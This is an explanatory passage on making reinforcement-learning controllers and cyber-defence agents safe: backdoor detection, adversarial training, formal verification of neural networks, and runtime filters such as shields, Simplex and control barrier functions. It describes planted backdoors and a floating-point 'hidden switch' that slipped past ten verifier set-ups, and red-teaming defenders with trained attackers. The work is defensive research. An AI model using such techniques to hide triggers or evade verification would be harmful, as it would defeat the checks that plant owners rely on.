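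Detecting a trigger doesn't remove the backdoor, as *BehaviorGuard* (2026) points out. It does let the system switch to a fallback, such as a playbook on the office network or the ordinary PLC rule at the tank. Methods that remove backdoors usually look for unusual rewards and then retrain the policy, which takes a lot of computation. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) instead searches for sequences of an opponent's actions that make the agent score badly, then plans around them while the agent is running. This kind of search could also find weaknesses that nobody planted.

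Controlling where the software comes from takes less effort than any of this. Comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with one from the developer's copy would show whether someone had altered them after release. It wouldn't expose a backdoor that came in through a training component, because the developer's copy would contain it too.

### What the defences gain and cost

Adversarial training means training the agent while an attacker interferes with it. The early results were weak. Zhang and colleagues cite an attempt on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, that raised the agent's score under attack from −21 to −5. In most of the environments they examined, simply adding attacked observations to the training data either made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks.

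Choosing how strong to make the attacks is difficult. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of false observations build up over an episode. If the attack is too strong, the agent fails whatever it does and has nothing to learn from, but if it is too weak, the agent gains little robustness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes alternating between training the attacker and training the agent, so that the attacks adapt as the agent learns.

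Zhang and colleagues smooth the agent's policy by adding a penalty during training whenever a small change in the observation would greatly change the agent's action probabilities. They report much better robustness to strong attacks across ten environments, and in several of them the agent also did better when nobody was attacking. Smoothing can still cause errors where a sharp change is correct. For example, a tank controller has to shut the valve at some level, and if smoothing makes that decision more gradual, the controller will sometimes shut it too early or too late.

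Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss that an attacker can cause:

$$\text{loss} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \, D$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and $D$ is the most that any allowed false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800. If false observations can shift the probabilities by 1 percentage point, the limit is 198 points. But the return can only range from −100 to 100, so the limit is almost useless as a safety guarantee, although the formula is still a good reason to use smoothing.

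The usual defence against attackers who act in the environment is to train with a variety of opponents. In McFadden and colleagues' MiniCAGE experiment, this cut the defenders' losses against one attacker by about a quarter but more than doubled them against the other. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which attacker the owner expects. The experiment also gives little evidence of how the defenders would do against an attacker unlike either of these.

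Co-evolution goes further by training attackers and defenders against each other over many rounds. Keeping earlier attackers in the pool helps prevent the defender from forgetting how to beat them. Masukawa and colleagues suggest using Trident this way but haven't tried it. It would take a lot of computing power, because training a planner against a single frozen defender already takes three high-end graphics processors, and co-evolution would repeat that training every round. The defender could also learn to beat language-model attackers that all attack in similar ways, yet remain weak against human attackers.

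Few studies test that last possibility. Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that managed part of the British programme, reported plans in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* for the programme's first exercise with human attackers shortly before it ended in March 2025. BAE Systems was also working with American military research teams to test defenders against attackers they hadn't faced in training. The newsletter gives no results for either.

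### Why passing every test sets no limit on the damage

Let $L(\pi, a)$ be the average loss that attacker $a$ causes to a defender with policy $\pi$. Testing finds the largest loss among the attackers tried, and that can't exceed the largest loss among all possible attackers:

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{tested}} L(\pi, a) \;\le\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{possible}} L(\pi, a)$$

Testing against more attackers can raise the left-hand side, but it can't show how far that side still is from the right-hand side. For accidents, ordinary statistics can put an upper bound on the risk. If a tank controller runs for 3,000 randomly chosen simulated days without an overflow, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one such day in 1,000 would end in an overflow. This reasoning fails for attacks because attackers don't choose days at random, but look for the one in a million on which the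 controller fails.

Several attackers in the Trident experiments would have made a defence look safer than it was. H-MARL 4 lost 315 points against the PPO attacker but 941 against the simulator's standard script, so a team that tested it only against the PPO attacker would have underestimated its losses by two thirds. In CyberWheel, by contrast, the PPO attacker did more damage than Trident.

The researchers also retrained Trident against H-MARL 3 three times without letting the coding model correct its errors. Two of the resulting attackers were weaker than the full version, but the third drove the defender's score down to −1,358, compared with about −850 for the full version. The researchers treat this run as an outlier and a sign of unstable training, which is reasonable if the aim is a reliable training method. For the defender's owner, it is the most important of the three runs because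 a real attacker needs only one successful run.

An attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Shaikh and colleagues trained a PPO attacker without a language model and did not tune the reward for this version. It repeated a single scouting action and took over no machines in 200 episodes. H-MARL Expert's perfect record against it suggests the attacker was poorly trained, since the attacker that combined PPO with a language model succeeded every time.

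A report on tests against adaptive attackers should give the attackers' budget and knowledge along with the result. Without these details, a statement that no attacker got through means little. A more useful report might state that the most damaging of ten attackers, each given a copy of the defender and 2,400 practice episodes, reduced the defender's score by 900 points. The team should report the worst run as well as the average. It should also train new attackers from scratch whenever it retrains the defender, because retraining may have removed the weaknesses the old attackers learned to exploit and introduced others. To put an upper limit on the damage, the team needs either a proof that covers every allowed input or a separate mechanism that restricts what the agent can do.

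## Proving properties of a neural network controller

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range, including rare inputs that tests miss. The proof applies to inputs caused by an attacker as well as those that arise by accident, provided the attacker can't push the input outside that range.

One set of problems in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for tools that verify neural networks, contains violations deliberately hidden so that the usual search methods struggle to find them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the overall winner found 45 of these violations, while a simple baseline tool that follows the network's gradient towards bad outputs found none.

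### A small proof

Many controllers are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose $y$ sets how far a valve opens, so it must never be negative. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the range of each input through the network. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second ReLU's range from the first's bounds $y$ between −1 and 2, so this method can't determine whether $y$ is ever negative.

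In fact $y$ can't be −1. The first term is 0 only when both inputs are 0, while the second is 1 only when $x_1$ is 1. Interval bounds lose this connection because they treat the two terms separately. Linear bounds keep some of it. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$, so

$$y \ge x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + 3x_2 - 1}{2} \ge -\frac{1}{2}$$

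This is closer, but still not a proof. The remaining error comes from the second ReLU, whose input can have either sign, so the next step is to split the problem there:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU passes its input through, and $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, the second ReLU gives 0, and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is also at least 0.

These cases cover every input, so $y$ is never negative.

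Verification tools do the same on a larger scale. Bound propagation computes bounds on each layer's outputs from the bounds on its inputs. Where the bounds are too loose to prove the property, branch-and-bound splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. The tool stops when it has proved the property for every part, found an input that breaks it (a counterexample) or run out of time.

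Each split can double the number of parts, so a network with $n$ ReLUs may need $2^n$ parts. For 300 ReLUs, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Tools can also split the input ranges, but the number of parts then grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Tools usually need far fewer splits, because the input to many ReLUs keeps the same sign over the whole range, as with the first ReLU in the example.

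### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a turn or "clear of conflict".

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, for example that a network always gives "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had been able to verify only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

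Reluplex, a tool by Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample to a property, which holds if none exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output and repairs them one at a time, splitting a ReLU into two cases only when repairs don't work. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLUs is NP-complete, so an efficient method for every network is unlikely to exist.

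Researchers have since adopted a set of 186 checks for the ACAS Xu networks. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check, and the winning tool took about two seconds on many of them. The tested property held in 139 checks and failed in 47. The networks are early prototypes, so the failures aren't evidence about aircraft in service.

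### What the tools can handle

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 checks (94 per cent). The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

| Task | Parameters per network | Checks | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
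| Aircraft instructions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 99% |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% |
| Small-image classification | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| Large-image classification | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some checks on the largest network let only one pixel change, which fixes the sign of the input to most ReLUs. The tools also had about 20 minutes for each of those checks, compared with 30 seconds for each small-image check. The organisers deliberately picked many hard cases for another set of image classifiers, and the best tool decided only 63 per cent of the cases in that set.

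A "holds" verdict is harder to trust than a "violated" one, because anyone can confirm a violation by running the counterexample through the network. The competition accepts "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Even so, the organisers found 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one tool and 58 from another. On one set of 200 checks, a tool called ACT returned "holds" every time, while the next best tool returned it 123 times. ACT may simply be better at those problems, but the designers of the set had filtered out most cases with violations, so the test would be unlikely to expose a faulty verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a plant owner can run two unrelated tools and investigate any disagreement.

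### From one decision to the whole loop

A proof about an ACAS Xu network covers one instruction at a time. Whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how the pilot responds and what the network advises next. Likewise, proving that the tank's controller network shuts the valve whenever the water is less than 6 cm below the rim does not by itself prove that the tank never overflows. That is a property of the closed loop, meaning the controller and the tank together.

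Reachability analysis proves closed-loop properties by following a whole set of states through time. Suppose the controller acts once a minute and opens the valve only if the water is at least 6 cm below the tank's rim. The pump is off, and an open valve raises the level by 4 to 6 cm a minute. The water starts 8 to 12 cm below the rim.

| Minute | Distance below the rim | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|
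| 0 | 8 to 12 cm | Opens the valve |
| 1 | 2 to 8 cm | Opens the valve at 6 cm or more, otherwise shuts it |
| 2 | 0 to just under 6 cm | Shuts the valve |
| 3 | 0 to just under 6 cm | Keeps the valve shut |

After minute 2 the set stops changing, so the tank never overflows while the pump stays off. But the analysis must record which water levels can occur with each valve position. If it allowed an open valve at any level in minute 1, water 2 cm below the rim could rise by 6 cm, and the analysis would wrongly predict an overflow. The interval bounds for the small network also ignored a connection between values, but here the error can grow at every step.

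This makes closed loops much harder to verify. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. At least one tool settled each of ten problems, but the tools used a simplified model of the pilot for one of them, a collision-avoidance system called VerticalCAS.

VerticalCAS tells a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The tools checked ten seconds of flight from four starting rates of descent. The aircraft stayed safe at the two slowest starting rates when the simulated pilot always chose the middle of the allowed accelerations, but only at the slowest rate when the pilot always chose the worst allowed acceleration. Both tests used the same networks, so a proof about the networks alone could not have shown this difference.

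The two problems that remained open were a cart balancing a pole and a docking spacecraft. The cart's controller acts 50 times a second and the property covers ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. One tool proved the property when each of the four starting ranges was 40 per cent as wide as required, which covers only 2.6 per cent of the required starting states. The spacecraft has a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and its speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggest that it obeys the limit, but no tool could prove this for the full range of starting speeds.

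Training can make a controller easier to verify. Researchers trained two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one normally, on single points, and the other on whole sets of states. The tool CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. A team that will need a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

### Certificates

A certificate can replace the step-by-step calculation with conditions on a single step. A barrier certificate is a function $B(s)$ of the state $s$ that meets three conditions:

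- $B(s) \ge 0$ in every starting state.
- $B(s) < 0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B(s) \ge 0$, then $B(s') \ge 0$ for every possible next state $s'$.

Together these mean that the system can never reach an unsafe state. For the tank, $B$ can be the distance from the water to the rim, which is negative in an overflow. If the distance is at least 6 cm, the open valve reduces it by at most 6 cm, so it stays at or above zero. If it is less, the valve is shut and the distance doesn't shrink. (Engineers also use barrier functions to filter a controller's actions while it runs.)

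A Lyapunov function $V(s)$ proves that the system settles at its target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. Suppose a different controller opens the valve to replace half the missing water each minute, but the flow may be 20 per cent higher or lower than expected. If the level is $e$ centimetres below the set point, it will be between $0.4e$ and $0.6e$ centimetres below after a minute. With $V = e^2$, $V$ falls to at most $0.36V$ each minute, so the level approaches the set point.

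When equipment is too complicated for anyone to guess a suitable function, researchers train a neural network to represent one. They then combine the certificate, the controller and the model of the equipment into one large network and give it to a verifier. VNN-COMP included 12 such safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools decided all 12, proving six valid and finding counterexamples for the other six. A controller may be safe even if its certificate fails, since a different certificate might prove it safe.

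### What a proof leaves out

A controller that never opens the inlet valve can't overflow the tank, so it passes the overflow check even though the plant runs out of water. The owner also needs a property that sets a minimum water level, assuming enough water is available. The two ACAS Xu properties above have a similar gap because they don't cover encounters at middle distances.

A wrong valve coefficient can undermine a proof, just as it misled the agent trained in a simulator. The result of a proof also depends on how often the controller is assumed to update. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a pendulum's controller works when it updates every 0.05 seconds, but a fourth tool, which modelled the controller as updating continuously, found that it fails.

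The drone controller in the VNN-COMP table has another gap between model and machine. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which made the problem easier for the tools. A proof of stability therefore applies to this approximation. To apply the proof to the drone, an engineer would also have to bound the difference between the approximation and the drone's motion.

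The proof often doesn't cover the sensors. An engineer can allow for a limited error in the level reading, but the forged reading described earlier falls further behind the true level each minute, so its error would eventually exceed any such limit.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about a network using exact real numbers, but computers round their calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can make a proof wrong. They found inputs that violated robustness claims a verifier had supposedly proved.

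Computers also differ in how they round. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 because the format can't hold $2^{24} + 1$ exactly, while in 64-bit arithmetic it comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this sum as a hidden switch in an image classifier. The classifier labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly on a 64-bit system, but only 0.11 per cent on a 32-bit one. They tested ten verifier set-ups, each running at the precision where the classifier was accurate, and none detected the switch.

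The order of additions can have the same effect. One version of the classifier, running on a graphics processor, misclassified nearly every image when it processed them one at a time but got nearly all of them right in batches of ten. The verifiers detected that version but all missed a subtler one, although none of the researchers' test systems triggered it.

Someone has to plant such a switch, so these results mainly concern networks from an untrusted supplier. Ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny, and proving a property with some margin protects against them. To rule out planted switches, the verifier has to use the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the installed controller. This is more feasible for a small controller on a single processor than for a network on a graphics card, where the order of operations can vary from run to run.

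### Why network defenders are harder

The office network's defender receives 52 bits and picks one of 145 actions. An owner might want to prove that it never restores the critical server when that server shows no sign of attack. If the defender always takes its highest-scoring action, this means proving that, for every such input, some other action scores higher than restoring the server.

Binary inputs are a manageable obstacle. A verifier can treat each bit as any number between 0 and 1, and a property that holds over that range also holds when each bit is exactly 0 or 1. If the verifier finds a counterexample in which a bit has a fractional value, it has to keep splitting the problem into smaller cases. VNN-COMP included 100 artificial networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no inputs, and four tools solved them all. These networks have only one hidden layer, so a trained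 defender's network could be harder to verify.

Many defenders, however, draw their actions at random from the policy's probabilities, so a proof about the most probable action doesn't cover the others. Even if the owner proves that the probability of an unwanted restore is at most one in 1,000 at each step, one could still happen in about 10 per cent of 100-step episodes.

Proving that the attacker never reaches the critical server is much harder, because it requires a model of the attacker. If every exploit succeeds in the model, the attacker may reach the server whatever the defender does. If each exploit instead has a probability of success, the proof depends on numbers that nobody can measure for a future attacker, whereas an engineer can measure the uncertain valve in the tank analysis.

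The computer network also changes, and a proof for 13 machines doesn't cover a fourteenth. Graph-based defenders such as KEEP can accept the new machine, but a general proof would have to cover every possible arrangement. With 32 machines there are 496 pairs, each of which might or might not communicate, so there are $2^{496}$ possible patterns.

Neither competition's problems include a network defender. The closest are the malware classifiers, which make a single decision about a file and have no closed loop. Some of the necessary tools are appearing, since NNV, a VNN-COMP entrant, can now analyse graph neural networks. But two of the closed-loop tools needed custom code to handle even VerticalCAS, which has only three numeric inputs and nine possible instructions. For now, proving a narrow property of a small defender's next action is more realistic than proving a guarantee about the outcome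 of an attack.

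## Limiting a learned component while it runs

A few lines of ordinary code can stop a learned network defender from restoring a healthy critical server. The code checks every command and blocks a restore of a critical server unless that server shows signs of attack. The owner does not need to prove anything about the defender's neural network, because a restore command it issues by mistake never reaches the server.

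A simple safety filter is a separate mechanism that checks each action the main controller proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that judges the action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a rule for how the filter changes an unsafe action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a filter doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof. The designs below need increasingly detailed knowledge of the system.

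### Action masks and rate limits

An action mask needs only a list of permitted actions, which can change with the situation. Suppose a defender's policy gives a probability of 0.6 to restoring the critical server, 0.3 to inspecting it and 0.1 to placing a decoy. If the mask forbids restoring the server, the probability of that action becomes zero and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The defender still samples its actions at random, but it cannot choose a forbidden one, whatever it observes.

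A mask can also improve performance by removing pointless actions. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compared PPO defenders in CybORG, two of which had masks that allowed only actions suited to the current signs of compromise. The network averaged 2 and 29 disruptions with the masked defenders, and 99 with the unmasked one. Some of that gain comes from the designers' knowledge built into the masks rather than from training.

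A rate limit restricts how fast the agent can act, for example by letting a valve move at most 5 per cent a minute. The earlier limit of five isolated machines an hour still allows 120 a day, so a network also needs a cap on how many machines the defender can keep isolated at once. If several agents share the cap, one program has to keep the count. In Silva's simulations, five agents could all use the last restore at the same time.

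### Shields

Unlike a simple mask, a shield looks ahead to what the attacker might do next, using a simplified model of the system's states and moves.

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, computed a shield for a network of five machines, including a database and its backup. At least three machines must stay active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed. The attacker must never have compromised or destroyed both the database and the backup at the same time. The model lets the attacker use its "destroy" action twice. The program treats the attack as a game in which the two sides take turns:

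1. It marks every state that breaks a rule.
2. It marks every state in which the attacker is about to move and at least one move leads to a marked state.
3. It marks every state in which the defender is about to move and all moves lead to marked states.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to mark.

The shield then allows only moves that lead to unmarked states. Of the 150,000 states, 100,000 broke a rule at the outset and 23,730 were still unmarked at the end. The starting state was among the unmarked states, so a safe defence exists in the model.

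Suppose four machines are active and the defender wants to isolate one. That would leave three, the fewest the rule allows. If the attacker holds one of those three and could then destroy it, leaving only two, the shield blocks the isolation.

Results with the shield also show how much a rule can weaken the defence. When Hsain and Almuhammadi trained both sides within these limits, an average of 53.9 per cent of the machines were free of the attacker and in service. Relaxing the rule to require only two active machines raised this to 77.9 per cent. Keeping the original rule but removing a direct link from the gateway to a workstation raised it to 80.7 per cent, so the owner of this network would gain more by removing the link than by relaxing the rule.

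This shield is more useful for planning than for controlling a live defender, because the model assumes that both sides see everything, including infections a real defender would not have noticed. Each extra machine also multiplies the model's number of states by five, so 13 machines would need about 59 billion states.

A shield can also account for chance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that calculates each action's risk, which is the probability that the system becomes unsafe even if every later choice is the safest available. A pre-shield masks actions above a chosen risk threshold before the agent decides. A post-shield replaces a risky action after the agent chooses it. If every action is too risky, the pre-shield allows the least risky one, so the agent can still do something dangerous. The threshold also applies to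 each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher.

### The Simplex arrangement

Simplex, which dates from the 1990s, combines an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the usual form, in which engineers certify the fallback and the switch between the two controllers in advance. The untrusted controller can then be an unverified neural network.

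The system has to switch to its fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time.

Suppose a larger water tank than before has a floor area of 10 square metres and a level limit of 8 m. The pump is off, and the open valve lets in 0.25 cubic metres a second, which raises the level by 0.25 m every ten seconds. The fallback takes 20 seconds to shut the valve, during which the level rises another 0.25 m. If the monitor checks every ten seconds, it has to hand over to the fallback whenever the level is above 7.5 m. At 7.6 m, waiting for the next check could let the level reach 8.1 m.

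The same arrangement can supervise a human. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Certifying the fallback in advance isn't always practical. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced this certification with checks made while the system runs, so even the fallback can be a neural network. They proved the arrangement safe and used it to prevent collisions between simulated F-16s whose controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

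Wang and colleagues warn that switching can cause erratic behaviour. If the agent reopens the tank's valve as soon as the level drops below 7.5 m, the valve will open and shut repeatedly. Returning control to the agent only once the level is below, say, 7.2 m reduces wear on the valve but leaves the agent in control less often.

### Control barrier functions

A filter based on a control barrier function restricts the agent gradually as it approaches the limit. The function $h(s)$ measures the remaining margin. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies

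$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use.

For the tank, $h$ is 8 m minus the level. Suppose $\alpha$ is a quarter, each step lasts ten seconds and, for now, the valve responds at once. At 7.6 m the margin is 0.4 m, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 m in the next step. Over 10 square metres that is one cubic metre of water, so the filter caps the net inflow (inflow minus outflow) at 0.1 cubic metres a second. If the agent's action would give a net inflow of 0.06, the filter changes nothing. If it would give 0.2, the filter reduces this to 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.3 m and lowers the cap to 0.075 for the following step. The level can approach 8 m but never pass it.

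This guarantee depends on the sensor. Suppose it reads 0.5 m low and the agent always fills the tank as fast as the filter allows.

| Step | Level with a correct sensor | Reading from the faulty sensor | True level with the faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.60 m | 7.10 m | 7.60 m |
| 1 | 7.70 m | 7.33 m | 7.83 m |
| 2 | 7.78 m | 7.49 m | 7.99 m |
| 3 | 7.83 m | 7.62 m | 8.12 m |
| 10 | 7.98 m | 7.95 m | 8.45 m |

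The same filter now lets the true level pass 8 m at the third step and approach 8.5 m, while every reading looks safe. Lowering the filter's limit to 7.5 m would allow for an error of this size, but not for a larger one forged by an attacker. A separate float switch that shuts the valve at a fixed height would help against faults and forgeries if it doesn't use the same sensor or network.

The filter also relies on its model. Suppose the level is 7.96 m and the pump removes 0.05 cubic metres a second. The filter allows a net inflow of 0.01, so the valve lets in 0.06. If the pump stops just after the check, the level rises by 0.06 m in ten seconds and passes the limit. Engineers can prevent this by calculating the cap as if the pump were already off.

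For more complicated equipment, finding a valid $h$ is the hard part, especially when the actuators have limited power. Wang and colleagues recommend numerical methods for systems with few state variables and known equations, because these methods come closest to finding the largest possible safe set. For systems with many variables, they recommend training a neural network to represent $h$, which makes the filter only as reliable as that network.

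### Predictive filters

A predictive filter simulates what would happen after the proposed action and allows the action only if it can find a plan that keeps the system safe from then on. Otherwise, it can carry out the rest of the last plan that passed this check.

Suppose the valve in the earlier example, which takes 20 seconds to close from fully open, is letting in 0.1 cubic metres a second. The level is 7.6 m, and the agent's chosen action is to leave the valve as it is. The Simplex monitor would already have taken over at 7.5 m, because it allows for the largest possible inflow. A predictive filter calculates that the level would reach 7.7 m after ten seconds, and that the partly open valve could then close in eight seconds, adding another 0.04 m. The peak of 7.74 m is within the limit, so the agent keeps control.

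The filter needs an accurate model and enough computing power to finish before the next action is due. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) calls it an open challenge to make predictive filtering both efficient and able to handle complex systems. The time limit hardly matters for a tank that takes minutes to fill, but it is much tighter for a fast aircraft.

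### Tests on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. AI agents have flown it in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams tested their agents first in simulation alone and then in simulations that included real hardware. One team trained a neural network and had it flying the aircraft within six months, whereas the programme's agents could take years.

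In September 2024 the same aircraft tested a filter called Guardrails, this time with a human pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Guardrails repeatedly predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

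$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Far from the limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup takes over. The constant $\beta$ sets how late the blending starts.

The filter passed all 14 test points over five flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another it limited the commanded g-force to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the actual force briefly overshot by a fraction of a g because the controls took time to respond. The simplified model had predicted no overshoot. An owner can allow for this by setting the filter's limit slightly inside the real one.

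These flights tested learned agents and the filter separately. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar filter with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The flight results are good evidence that such a filter can run on a real aircraft and keep a test pilot within set limits, but a learned agent might push against those limits in ways that a test pilot wouldn't.

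### Whether agents come to depend on the filter

An agent trained with a filter may never learn to avoid danger, because the filter always intervenes. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to study this. They tested agents with the filter on and off, and trained some with a penalty for each intervention. The table shows the success rates of agents trained with PPO and a Simplex filter.

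| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

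They found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. This is partly due to chance, since agents with the same settings but different random seeds can turn out differently. The penalty made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it. The agents that performed well most consistently with the filter off had trained without a filter and with a penalty for breaking the safety limits. That is a reasonable way to train in a simulator, where breaking a limit does no harm.

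Adding the filter only after training can reduce an agent's performance. In *FAITH* (2026), agents that hadn't trained with the filter's corrections earned less reward because they hadn't adapted to them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that an agent's dependence on the filter doesn't matter if the filter stays on in use, but this is true only while the filter works. If the agent can't operate safely alone, a single failure of the filter can cause an accident, so the owner shouldn't count the agent and the filter as two independent protections. It therefore makes sense to train the agent with the filter that the system will use, and also to test it with the filter off.

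### Undoing a defender's actions

Network defenders can use masks, caps and small shields, but barrier functions and predictive filters are harder to apply because nobody has reliable equations for an attacker's behaviour. Automatic rollback partly makes up for this by limiting how long a mistake lasts. Before the defender changes a firewall rule, the system saves the old one. The system restores the old rule if essential services stop responding or nobody confirms the change within ten minutes.

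The rollback has to work even if the action has cut the machine off from the network. A timer on the machine can restore the connection when a remote command can't get through. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed the problem on a large scale, because withdrawing the update didn't fix machines that could no longer start.

Rollback can also let an intruder back in if the isolation was correct but the analyst is asleep when the timer reconnects the machine. The timer therefore suits machines whose disconnection would do more harm than a possible intrusion. Some actions can't be undone. Reinstalling a server's software, for example, can erase recent work and evidence of the attack.

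### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A defender can also hand over control when the computer network behaves in a way the defender never encountered in training. One way to do this is with a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of readable conditions and actions that the system runs through at every step. Some branches can call neural networks. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a defender, which switches between learned policies as the attacker's behaviour changes.

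*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) added a check for unfamiliar situations on the 13-machine office network. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of the two scripted attackers. While the defender runs, the check looks up the combination of the previous observation, the defender's action and the new observation in these records. If the combination is too rare, the tree restores the affected machine before doing anything else.

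The result depends heavily on the threshold for "too rare". When the check flagged only combinations that never appeared in the records, it flagged 15 of 1,000 new episodes against the attacker that takes over each section in turn, and one of 1,000 against the attacker that takes the shortest route. When the researchers raised the threshold to a frequency of one in 100,000, it flagged all 1,000 episodes against the first attacker and 782 against the second. With a million recorded steps, that threshold also catches any combination recorded fewer than ten times, and most episodes contain at least one.

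Even the lowest threshold causes 15 false interventions in 100,000 steps, or about one every five days if a step lasts a minute. The rate would probably be higher on a real network, where traffic is much more varied than in the simulator.

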